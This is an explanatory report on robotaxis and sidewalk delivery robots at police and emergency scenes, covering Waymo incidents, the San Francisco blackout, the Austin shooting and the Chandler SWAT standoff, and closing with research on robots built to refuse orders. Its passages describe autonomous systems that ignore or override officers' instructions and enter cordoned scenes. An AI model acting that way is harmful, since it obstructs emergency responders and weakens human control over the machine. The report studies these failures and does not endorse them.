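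An officer might walk off while a van blocks the car's view. A car that obeys every order until it sees a release would then wait for a signal that never comes. It could call a remote human assistant after, say, ten seconds without seeing the officer, and stay put until the assistant answers. The assistant sees only what the car's cameras show, but a person can usually tell whether the officer has left or is standing behind the van.

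### A freeway and a strip of tape

Waymo finished sending out the hand-signal update on 6 November 2026. On the same day, one of its cars tried to get past a line of highway patrol cars on northbound Interstate 280.

The officers were running a traffic break so that a crew could clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, which holds everyone behind them to the same speed. Hogan has seen a single trooper control six lanes this way. Nobody raises a hand or puts up a sign, so it works only because drivers infer the order. Hogan was confused the first time he encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed back.

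In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video of the Waymo approaching the held traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. A cruiser then swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that the car was briefly on the shoulder before police blocked that too. According to Police1, the highway patrol said that the car "ultimately complied", which is a generous description because police had already blocked its way. The patrol also said it had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident, so the officers had only their own cars to stop it.

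This doesn't show that the new software failed, because Waymo described that recall as concerning intersections with manual traffic control. The freeway had no intersection and, as far as the reports go, no hand signal; the officers gave the order with their cars. Unlike the car on 8 May, which accepted an order and then dropped it, this Waymo seems never to have registered one, much like the car that drove around the motorcycle officer guarding the San Francisco motorcade. A better memory for gestures would not help in either case. The cars would need a more general habit of hanging back when a police vehicle with its lights on is doing something strange ahead.

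A Phoenix case two weeks later is closer to the crash. On the night of 20 November, the day Waymo announced the recalls, one of its cars entered a taped-off area where police were investigating a collision that had seriously injured two people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reported that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. An officer called Waymo's support line, and staff guided the car out remotely.

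Waymo gave the station a different account. It said its empty car was waiting to turn right beside a police SUV when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the SUV's rear bumper. The tape came off the bumper and fell to the ground in front of the car, which then inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. After the officer called support, the car backed up and left by another route.

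In both accounts, the car moved forward at a police scene before anyone had told it to go. The accounts differ mainly on whether the tape was still up. If it was, the software either failed to detect the tape or detected it and drove on anyway. If Waymo is right, the car waited while the tape was up and then treated its fall as permission to go, which is the same mistake as concluding that no officer is present when one is hidden from view. A human driver who had just watched an officer put up the tape would assume it had come loose.

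Waymo's version is more detailed, and the company has the car's recordings, but it has an obvious interest in giving the milder account. FOX 10 Phoenix listed the video and Phoenix police among its sources. The station's report places the car near 17th Avenue, while Waymo places it at 19th Avenue. The two accounts could still describe the same event if the video begins after the tape came down, and footage from the minute before would show whether it does.

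According to Waymo, the car obeyed the officer's stop signal and stayed where it was until support moved it. The update may not explain the stop, because the officer was standing right in front of the bumper, and a Waymo will normally stop for anyone standing there, whether or not they are signalling.

### Will the update hold?

Waymo has already tried to fix another problem in which its cars stop correctly and then leave too soon. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo that failed to "stop and remain stopped" for a school bus, as NHTSA's letter to the company put it. Waymo recalled its software that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars which had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm "would proceed again" before the bus had finished its stop.

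The update Waymo sent out doesn't seem to have been enough. In November 2026, after numerous reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A larger fleet and closer scrutiny would produce more reports even if each car had improved, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A query is also not a finding, but violations did continue after the update.

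A school bus's order to stop should be easier for a driverless car to follow than a traffic officer's. The order begins when the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, and ends when the lights go off and the sign folds away. An officer's order often has no such clear ending. If Waymo's cars still leave too early when stopped for school buses, there is reason to doubt that one round of updates was enough to make them wait for an officer.

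The same 2025 filing may help explain why the cars are so ready to move. Waymo wrote that it had designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That aim is reasonable, and cities have complained about driverless cars blocking the way. But it gives a waiting car a reason to move, which the software must weigh against the order to stay. A similar conflict could arise where an officer is directing traffic at an intersection, if the planner treats its own car, stopped at a green light, as an obstruction.

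Waymo told Engadget that both November recalls were standard steps in validating and refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A fairly cheap track test would show whether the hand-signal fix works. An officer would stop the car, a truck would drive between them, and testers would count how often the car moved before the officer waved it on. They would then repeat the test with the officer walking away behind the truck, and time how long the car stayed stopped. News coverage of the recall included no such results.

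## Vehicles that freeze in emergencies: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin shooting

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's cars stopped at them with their hazard lights blinking. A few stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

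Many of these cars were waiting for a remote assistant to confirm that they could cross, and the assistants had fallen behind. Nobody had ordered the cars to stop, and they weren't disobeying an order, unlike the car that drove off when it lost sight of an officer.

### Waiting for permission at dark signals

Waymo designed its software to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. But a working light can look dark when the sun is behind it or a truck hides part of it, and driving through a live red light could kill someone. When it is unclear whether a light is dead, the car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set up this check early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and the check had worked in smaller outages.

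Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for about five hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right because only 829 were there.

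Not every stop happened at a dark signal, since Waymo pointed out that its cars also stop for erratic drivers, congested merges and stationary vehicles ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there was at most about one long stop at a dark signal for every four crossings. The true rate is lower, but Waymo did not break the stops down by cause.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve most of the rest, a little over 60 cars, and first responders moved two. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first would not publicly disclose the number of stops. At a city hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the count does not distinguish short stops from long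 ones.

The city describes more serious consequences than Waymo does. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about first responders' experience.

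City dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's hearing paper. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, described the delays to the city's supervisors. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road and said "they complied," according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

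Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. First responders usually rely on it to get a stuck car moved, and that evening they had more stuck cars than ever. Getting into the driver's seat doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company still has to put the car in manual mode. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, said at the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move the car even when firefighters reach them.

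### How a queue tips over

A small model shows why the cars could cope for five hours and then jam within one. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each minute, s the minutes an assistant spends on each, and c the number of assistants. The share of the assistants' time that the requests take up is

ρ = λs / c.

While ρ is below 1, the assistants keep up, and a car waits only when several requests happen to arrive together. Once ρ reaches 1, the assistants can no longer clear the backlog, and the wait grows until the surge ends.

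Waymo has published one of the three numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 2026, two months after the blackout. The company has not disclosed the request rate. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), it described the average time between a request and the answer only as "a matter of seconds".

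The example below uses Waymo's 70 assistants, but the request rates and the half minute of work per request are invented. At that pace, all 70 assistants can answer a total of 140 requests a minute. The waits follow from the standard assumptions that requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
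| 98 | 70% | Practically none |
| 126 | 90% | About 1 second |
| 133 | 95% | About 5 seconds |
| 139 | 99% | Nearly a minute |
| 150 | 107% | Keeps growing: 2 minutes after 28 minutes, 4 minutes after 56 |

A manager watching waiting times would notice almost no change until the assistants were about 95 percent busy. After that, increasing the load by about an eighth would be enough to overwhelm the system. Waymo's timeline roughly fits this pattern, although it was getting dark by 5 pm, which may have made the signals harder to judge and raised the number of requests.

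The time per request matters as much as the number of requests. If a chaotic scene makes the average request take 35 seconds instead of 30, the same 70 people can answer only 120 a minute. They can no longer keep up with 126 requests a minute, which caused a one-second wait before.

The model favors Waymo by counting all 70 assistants. They serve every city and handle only the types of request they are certified for, so fewer than 70 were probably available for San Francisco's dark signals. The model also leaves out two factors in Waymo's favor. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, and its managers say they can add assistants when demand rises. However, Waymo said that cars in the blackout waited until an assistant had dealt with the request.

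A real queue can't grow forever either, since a waiting car doesn't send a new request at every junction. At worst, every car in the area is standing still. But stationary cars create more work. Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the images were blocking other robotaxis. If the assistants answer requests strictly in order, they may clear a car at the back of a line while the car at the front is still blocking the rest. Smith thought that companies in general manage these queues poorly and that bad sorting can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff would by itself.

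He also questioned whether a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has reached a minimal risk condition. If it hasn't, he said, the system arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system provides its own fallback. If pausing in the lane isn't an acceptable fallback, the designers also have to decide what the car should do when nobody answers, such as crossing slowly after 30 seconds as if at a four-way stop, or turning off and parking.

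### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A dark light in a marked region is probably dead, so cars there need to send fewer requests.

In the model, marking the region is a better fix than hiring. If a third of the 150 requests a minute concern dark signals, and marking the region removes four out of five of those, the load falls to 110 a minute and the wait almost disappears. The same relief from hiring would take roughly 25 more assistants, at short notice, on a Saturday evening.

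The drawback is that a person no longer checks each crossing, though this check was never perfect. According to the Texas Tribune, federal investigators preliminarily found that a Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus in January 2026 because a remote assistant wrongly told it that it could. When the power is out across a third of a city, the software's reading of a dark traffic light is probably about as reliable as a hurried assistant's.

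The fix is narrow, however. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion. The episode shows that causes other than a blackout can still leave many cars needing help at once. It doesn't show that the blackout update failed, because no dark signals are known to have been involved. KQED reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the March hearing, sent Waymo a letter of inquiry about the incident.

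At that hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and now sorted operational problems by priority. Cooper couldn't say how many people Waymo had added to handle surges, and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. A company can meet California's 30-second answering standard during a surge only if its hotline has enough staff of its own.

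### Austin, 1 March 2026

The day before that hearing, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. An ambulance commander told the city council that about eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which turned round and took another route, The Austin Chronicle reported. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

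In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo said the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way. The bystander's video shows it inching forward without getting out of the way. Both descriptions could be right, because a car halfway through a U-turn blocks the street and will keep stopping there if people and vehicles keep appearing in front of it. The car was doing roughly what the ambulance needed, but too slowly to help.

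An officer spoke to Waymo's staff through the car, got in and drove it into a parking garage. Accounts differ on how long this took. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reported that the car blocked the road for more than a minute. The Texas Tribune, also working from video, counted less than two minutes from the officer's arrival. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) paraphrased police as later telling the council that it took "a few minutes". The police may have been counting from when the car stopped.

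Robert Luckritz, the chief of the county's ambulance service, said crews had reached the shooting within 57 seconds. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he said of the blockage. His assessment is credible because the first crews were treating people several minutes before the car got in the way. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport safety group in Texas, saw progress in the episode, since four years earlier there was no system that let a police officer get in and move such a car.

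A second jam that night may have been more serious than the blocked ambulance on Nueces Street, which became famous through a video. Firefighters had cleared a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Minutes after the first blockage, they found four or five Waymos stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances waiting behind them. Battalion chief Matt Holmes told the council that police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars southbound, but the cars left only after responders had reached Waymo's remote staff. In the Austin Chronicle's account, the city's assurance that patients were not harmed covers the first blockage, but with 15 people injured, getting the later ambulances through mattered too.

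Lieutenant William White told the same meeting that driverless cars obey traffic signals more than they obey the officers directing traffic. That explains many of Austin's complaints but doesn't quite fit this one, because Holmes said the light went through several cycles while his crew waved. Cars following the signal would have left on the first green. Something else was holding them, perhaps the flashing lights ahead or a closure on their digital map. Waymo has given its explanation to officials only in confidence.

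Austin expects companies to draw a geofence of about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. The one on 1 March was late and much smaller. A prompt, full-size geofence would probably have kept the group of Waymos away from Sixth and Guadalupe, unless they were already inside it. A geofence helps with cars already inside only if it makes them leave, and these cars apparently couldn't determine how to do so.

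Police also had to move a Waymo in Dallas, where body camera video shows a deputy constable driving away an empty car that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Waymo had come to the city only in late February, and in early March local emergency officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars.

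In Austin on 14 September, an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A hotel guest filmed the encounter, which AutoSpies called a slow-motion standoff. In its brief report, AutoSpies didn't say how long the delay lasted or explain the car's behaviour, so the incident adds an example to the pattern but little evidence about the cause.

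### Counting the failures

San Francisco's officials made a similar complaint long before the blackout. In a presentation to state regulators in August 2023, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, counted about 50 written reports from the fire department that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. They sorted them into five groups:

- cars that obstructed crews on the way to an emergency
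- cars that blocked the way in or out of a fire station
- cars that intruded on a fire department operation
- contact or near misses with firefighters or their equipment
- unpredictable driving close to an emergency

The officials had also received almost 600 reports of incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and thought these were a fraction of the total. The figures cover Cruise as well as Waymo, so they are a poor baseline for judging Waymo today.

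They point out that an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the intersection to discuss a single car with a remote adviser, which applies directly to Sixth and Guadalupe. The official remedy for a car that ignores hand signals therefore requires either the officer to stop giving them or a second person to make the call.

Austin keeps a public log of complaints about all driverless car companies. It held 230 entries in early March 2026 and 248 by the council meeting on 29 April. The entries include collisions, near misses, stalled or blocking cars, and cars that ignored police directions. In one serious incident that Holmes described to the council, a Waymo entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and was still stuck there after the hose had filled with pressurised water. The city doesn't independently verify the complaints it logs, and publicity from the shooting may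 account for some of the newer ones.

Officials from both cities took their concerns to NHTSA at a private meeting in March 2026. Carroll told the regulators that San Francisco was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon", according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. The Jalopnik article relays a WIRED report and wrongly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so its details should be read with some caution. NHTSA evidently took the general complaint seriously, because in July its head wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026).

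Backsliding is a stronger claim than a rise in incidents, because it means that the cars now fail at things they used to manage. Experienced responders are well placed to notice this, but they are also more likely to remember failures than the times a car got out of the way. The fleet has also grown. If encounters triple while failures double, the failure rate per encounter falls by a third, but fire crews still see twice as many failures.

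Waymo did not send anyone to the Austin meeting. It said it had already answered the city's questions, given officials a confidential overview of the night and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. More broadly, it defends itself by citing its crash record. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claimed 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. In a September 2026 post on its first 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) claimed 93 percent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, but if they are even roughly right, the cars have prevented many injuries, and a few blocked ambulances would not outweigh that.

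The crash record can't settle the complaint about emergencies, though, because a car that freezes in the road will seldom hit anyone. Freezing may even improve the figures. Any harm would fall on a patient waiting for an ambulance several streets away, who won't appear in crash statistics. The Texas Tribune compares 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024 with two that Austin recorded involving a self-driving car, but this means little without the miles each group drove.

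Judging whether driverless cars are worse than people in emergencies requires knowing how often driverless cars meet an emergency vehicle or scene, and how often human drivers block one in the same circumstances. Human drivers also get in the way when they double-park outside fire stations or panic at sirens, but neither city has presented a comparable count of this alongside its figures for driverless cars.

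Even a good average would not show what went wrong in the blackout, because a fleet could block ambulances less often than human drivers over a whole year and still do much worse on the evening when the city most needs clear streets. Human drivers at 7,000 dark signals make mistakes independently, and most recover within seconds. Waymo's cars relied on one shared pool of assistants, so they got stuck at the same time when the pool ran short, and the phone line for getting them moving again failed too.

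California's new reports may not fill the gap. Companies must now tell the DMV about each "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California State Assembly notes that the department had previously learned of them only from social media and the news. But the term excludes cars that eventually drive off by themselves, so at most a little over 60 of the stops during the blackout would count. The other 1,500 or so would not appear in the reports, even if a car blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes before driving off. The utilities commission does collect figures for those stops, but when Waymo released its figures for the blackout, the company reserved the right to keep its regular quarterly reports confidential.

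## Street robots: an emergency button that reached no police, and a crossed police line

In 2019, a fight broke out in the parking lot of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles. Cogo Guebara pressed the emergency alert button on a police robot patrolling nearby. A voice from the robot told her to "step out of the way". She kept pressing the button, but the robot continued along its programmed route, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean.

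The robot was a K5, made by the security company Knightscope. It was named HP RoboCop, and Gizmodo reported that it had the word "POLICE" on its body. But the city's police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the robot could not summon officers, according to Futurism. The button called Knightscope instead, IFLScience reported. Guebara said that it "just kept ringing and ringing", which suggests that nobody at the company answered.

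Someone then dialled 911. Business Insider wrote that Guebara made the call herself, while IFLScience named another witness, Rudy Espericuta. Fifteen minutes later, a woman involved in the fight left on a stretcher with a cut on her head. The press accounts don't include how long Guebara spent pressing the button, so it's unclear how much it delayed the call. They all retell the same NBC News report, so they don't independently confirm one another.

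Guebara's request for help was an order in the same sense as an officer's raised palm, but it failed for a different reason. The robot registered the button press and placed a call, as designed, but the call went to a company that could at best have phoned the police itself. The interface accepted her order and then delivered it to someone who couldn't carry it out, or to nobody, so a more capable robot with the same phone connection wouldn't have helped her either.

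Sending such calls to a company first can filter out false alarms, such as those from children pressing the button. Burglar alarm companies also often screen alarms before they contact the police. But screening only works if someone answers the call, and remote staff can be a bottleneck for a park robot, as they were for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

The robot probably spoke because its navigation software detected Guebara in its path and played the usual request to move, not because she had pressed the button for help. According to Business Insider, the button was on the robot's front, so anyone pressing it while the robot was moving had to stand in its way. If pressing the button had also stopped the robot, Guebara would at least have known that the press had registered.

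### What the "POLICE" label promised

A person interviewed for Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* argued that people see robots in science fiction before they see them in real life, and that the stories shape how they react. Winfield (2013), in *A crisis of expectations*, had already described "expectation gaps" between what people think robots do and what they really do. A police department that calls its robot RoboCop encourages such expectations. But Guebara's expectation wasn't far-fetched. Most people would expect an emergency button on a machine marked "POLICE" to reach the police, as they would with an emergency phone on a pole.

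The label may have been useful because people believed it. According to paid content carried by National Geographic (2021), crime reports in the park had dropped by 46 percent and arrests had risen by 27 percent since the robot's arrival in 2019. This is weak evidence because it is advertising, has no other park for comparison, and probably covers most of 2020, when the pandemic changed how people used public places. If the robot deterred anyone, it was presumably because officers seemed to be watching through it, the same impression that led Guebara to use the button.

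The button offered little to anyone with a working phone, because at best it would do what a 911 call does and at worst it would delay that call. It could help someone without a phone, but that person would also be at the greatest risk if nobody answered. A label saying "This button calls Knightscope. In an emergency, dial 911" would have looked less impressive, but Guebara would have known what to do.

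### The tape at Hollywood High School

On 13 September 2022, Los Angeles police closed off the area around Hollywood High School after reports of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. At about 10 am, a sidewalk delivery robot, identified by American Police Beat (2022) as "Connie", reached the yellow police tape. A TV cameraman lifted the tape, and the robot went under it and rolled past confused officers.

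William Gude, who runs the police watchdog account Film the Police LA, posted a video of the robot that soon had more than 650,000 views. Many viewers thought it showed a robot ignoring the police. VICE wrote that the robot had "decided that no police tape or crime scene" would stop its delivery.

The robot's owner, Serve Robotics, gave a different account in TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022). Serve requires a remote operator to monitor and assist its robots at every intersection. An operator also takes control when a robot can't find a way around an obstacle within 30 seconds. This robot had just finished a delivery and was approaching an intersection, so an operator took over. The operator paused the robot at the tape, then drove it on when bystanders raised the tape and apparently waved the robot through.

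Serve had a commercial reason to blame an employee, because it sells robots that are supposed to drive themselves. The video is consistent with its account, but also with the robot treating the tape as an obstacle and driving on by itself once the way was clear. Serve's logs would show which happened. The company did admit breaking its own rule. In Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*, a spokesperson said that Serve's standard procedure was to reroute rather than cross barrier tape, and that the supervisor had believed "they were being waved through".

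If Serve is right, this order, unlike Guebara's, reached a person who could stop the robot. The operator saw the police tape through the robot's cameras and understood it well enough to pause, but then followed a signal to cross from a man with no authority over the cordon. Entering a suspected shooting scene called for better evidence than a wave, and the robot had no urgent reason to cross, although a man lifting police tape may look authorized to do so on a small video feed.

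A bystander in the video asked, "what if there's a bomb?" VICE noted that the worry was not far-fetched, since Dallas police had killed a suspect in 2016 by strapping explosives to a robot. The officers at the school had no quick way to find out what was in the box or who was driving the robot.

By Serve's account, a person was already controlling the robot at the tape and stopped it, so the incident shows little about what the software would have done. That account doesn't support the lesson drawn by Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, who told TechCrunch that the company needed to rely more on AI because people make so many mistakes. "The funny thing is that the robot did the right thing; it stopped," he said. Gude told Gizmodo that the robot kept trying aggressively to get round the tape before the cameraman lifted it. If so, either the operator was looking for a gap or the software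 was doing so before the operator took over.

Kashani's claim that remote operators need more context is better supported. In March 2026, a robot from another company, Coco, crashed into a glass bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, a Coco vice president blamed poor light, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter. Serve's operators work in a similar way. Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'* shows one in a command centre, guiding a robot with a game controller while watching several camera feeds. An operator relying on those feeds can easily miss a sheet of glass or fail to notice that the man holding the tape is carrying a television camera.

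After the tape incident, Kashani said Serve was working on new protocols. It would train staff to follow the existing procedure and write rules for when someone tries to wave a robot through a barricade. He also suggested using live police information to help robots avoid incidents, and having the software recognise officers and remind operators of local law. The rule about waving addresses this mistake most directly. The police feed would do more if it worked, because the robot would never reach the tape, but someone at a chaotic scene would have to enter the closure promptly.

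### Dot at a police standoff

In June 2026, a SWAT team surrounded a house in Chandler, Arizona, and a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into the scene. Police ordered it to turn around, but it stayed, according to NBC News' *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). The officers were using flash-bangs, which are non-lethal stun explosives, on a window of the house.

The police eventually contacted DoorDash, and a technician came and loaded Dot onto a truck.

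Dot probably wasn't refusing to obey the officers, since there is no evidence that it understood them. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, joked that the robot had apparently decided the operation "was no reason to be late with an order". Moritz, in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*, quotes DoorDash as saying that Dot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene. Dot had fallen back on the same default as a stuck driverless car.

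Stopping was reasonable while explosives were going off, but a design that leaves Dot parked inside the perimeter doesn't meet the police's need to get it out. DoorDash's defence also doesn't explain why Dot entered. *Meet Dot*, the company's public introduction to the robot, claims that Dot has safely navigated road closures and emergency vehicles in testing. A SWAT perimeter may look like neither, particularly if the police haven't closed it off with cones or tape.

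The officers' spoken order seems to have reached nobody who could act on it. DoorDash lists lidar, radar, cameras and "other sensors" on Dot, but describes no way for a person in the street to speak to the robot or its operators. It does say that remote operators can step in, and that a local team handles anything they can't resolve. In Chandler, the local team eventually did what the police wanted. The reports don't explain why a remote operator couldn't have reversed Dot out, or state how long the technician took to arrive.

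Moritz thinks the police could lawfully have disabled the robot but may not have known how to do so safely, or may have preferred to concentrate on the suspect. DoorDash does not describe a way to disable Dot that is as simple as opening a Waymo's door, and Dot's compartments stay locked until the delivery arrives.

Dot's appearance doesn't make any of this obvious. Fortune (2025) called the robot "intentionally adorable", and its round lights can look like eyes at night. A face suggests that something is paying attention, so it is natural to try shouting at Dot first. An officer facing a plain metal box might look for a phone number sooner. This is a small drawback of the friendly design, and a large phone number printed beside the lights would remove much of it.

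On 23 June, the police department in Paradise Valley, another Phoenix suburb, published a notice to prepare residents for Dot. The department asked them to give the robot space and not to obstruct or interfere with it. The notice included a link to DoorDash's introduction but no number to call if a robot was in the way.

### Medical emergencies and bystanders

About two months before the Chandler standoff, two delivery robots met on a sidewalk in Hollywood where about six police officers, firefighters and paramedics were helping a man in distress. Both robots stopped, and one backed away after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until responders wheeled the man away on a stretcher, according to Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*.

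The robots appeared to be Serve's. If they were, the plan to route them around police incidents either wasn't working or didn't cover a medical call on a sidewalk, which might never appear in a police feed. Futurism doesn't mention anyone ordering the robots to leave, so it isn't clear that they disobeyed an order. The crew may have been too busy to deal with a machine that wasn't touching anyone. The man filming, who runs the same watchdog account that recorded the 2022 tape crossing, said the police would have arrested him for standing that close. They probably would at least have told him to move, since telling a person to move is quick and usually works.

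In another Hollywood case, in January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco robot, and a second ambulance had to finish the journey. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) doesn't say whether the ambulance had its siren on, or whether a person or software was steering the robot. It's therefore unclear whether the robot missed a signal to give way, its operator reacted too late, or the ambulance driver was at fault.

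Members of the public are in a weaker position than the police, who can at least get a company to send someone. VICE obtained records from Santa Monica, where Coco first launched, and found that pedestrians and police often didn't know how to interact with the company's robots. According to a March 2021 police report, a man lifted a Coco robot above his head and threw it onto the sidewalk.

Standing in front of a robot is gentler and usually stops it, but that can also lead to arrest. On 14 October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for blocking a delivery robot. Sottile (2026) reports in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* that she had made a habit of standing in front of them. Blocking is also a limited form of command because it can only make a robot stop. Someone who needs a stopped robot to move out of the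 way still has to reach its operator.

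## Robots designed to refuse orders

The delivery robots at the police tape in Hollywood and the standoff in Chandler probably didn't refuse anything, because a machine has to understand an order before it can refuse it. Researchers in a small field are trying to build robots that can understand an order, recognize when obeying it would be harmful or pointless, and then refuse and explain why.

Most of this work consists of laboratory demonstrations and written proposals. The three main designs come from research on household, care and guide robots, but they are useful for thinking about cars because each specifies when a machine should refuse an order and what the person giving the order can do in response.

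### Five tests for accepting an order

In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, the Tufts University roboticists Briggs and Scheutz (2015) proposed the best-known design, in which a robot accepts an order only if the answers to five questions are satisfactory.

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
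5. Permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

The first three are uncontroversial, since a printer already does something similar when it reports an empty paper tray. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues illustrate the other two with robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger in the street who says "Please follow me". Another is helping a contractor and, when asked for one more plank for the floor, rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

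In the Tufts software, the last two tests come down to one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts an order as a goal if its role obliges it to carry out the order and nothing permits it to leave the order undone. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do ordinary things, and an administrator can also give it a reserved set of orders. In the demonstration, the robot may leave an order undone only if carrying it out might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

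Briggs and Scheutz tested order refusal on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge. The robot accepted the goal because it could walk, the speaker had the right role to give the order, and nothing in its stored information indicated that walking was unsafe. The walking routine switched on the sonar, which found no surface ahead, and the routine failed. The robot replied that it couldn't do that "as there is no support ahead".

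The person repeated the order. The robot had by then added the missing surface to its beliefs, so the safety rule applied and the robot declined without trying, saying, "But, it is unsafe." The person said, "I will catch you." The software treated this as an exception to the rule, and the robot walked when the person gave the order a third time.

Only the second of the robot's two refusals was a decision to reject the order. In the first, the robot was already obeying when it detected a failure, like a car that sets off and then brakes. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and the researchers had hand-written the part that turns a reason into a spoken explanation.

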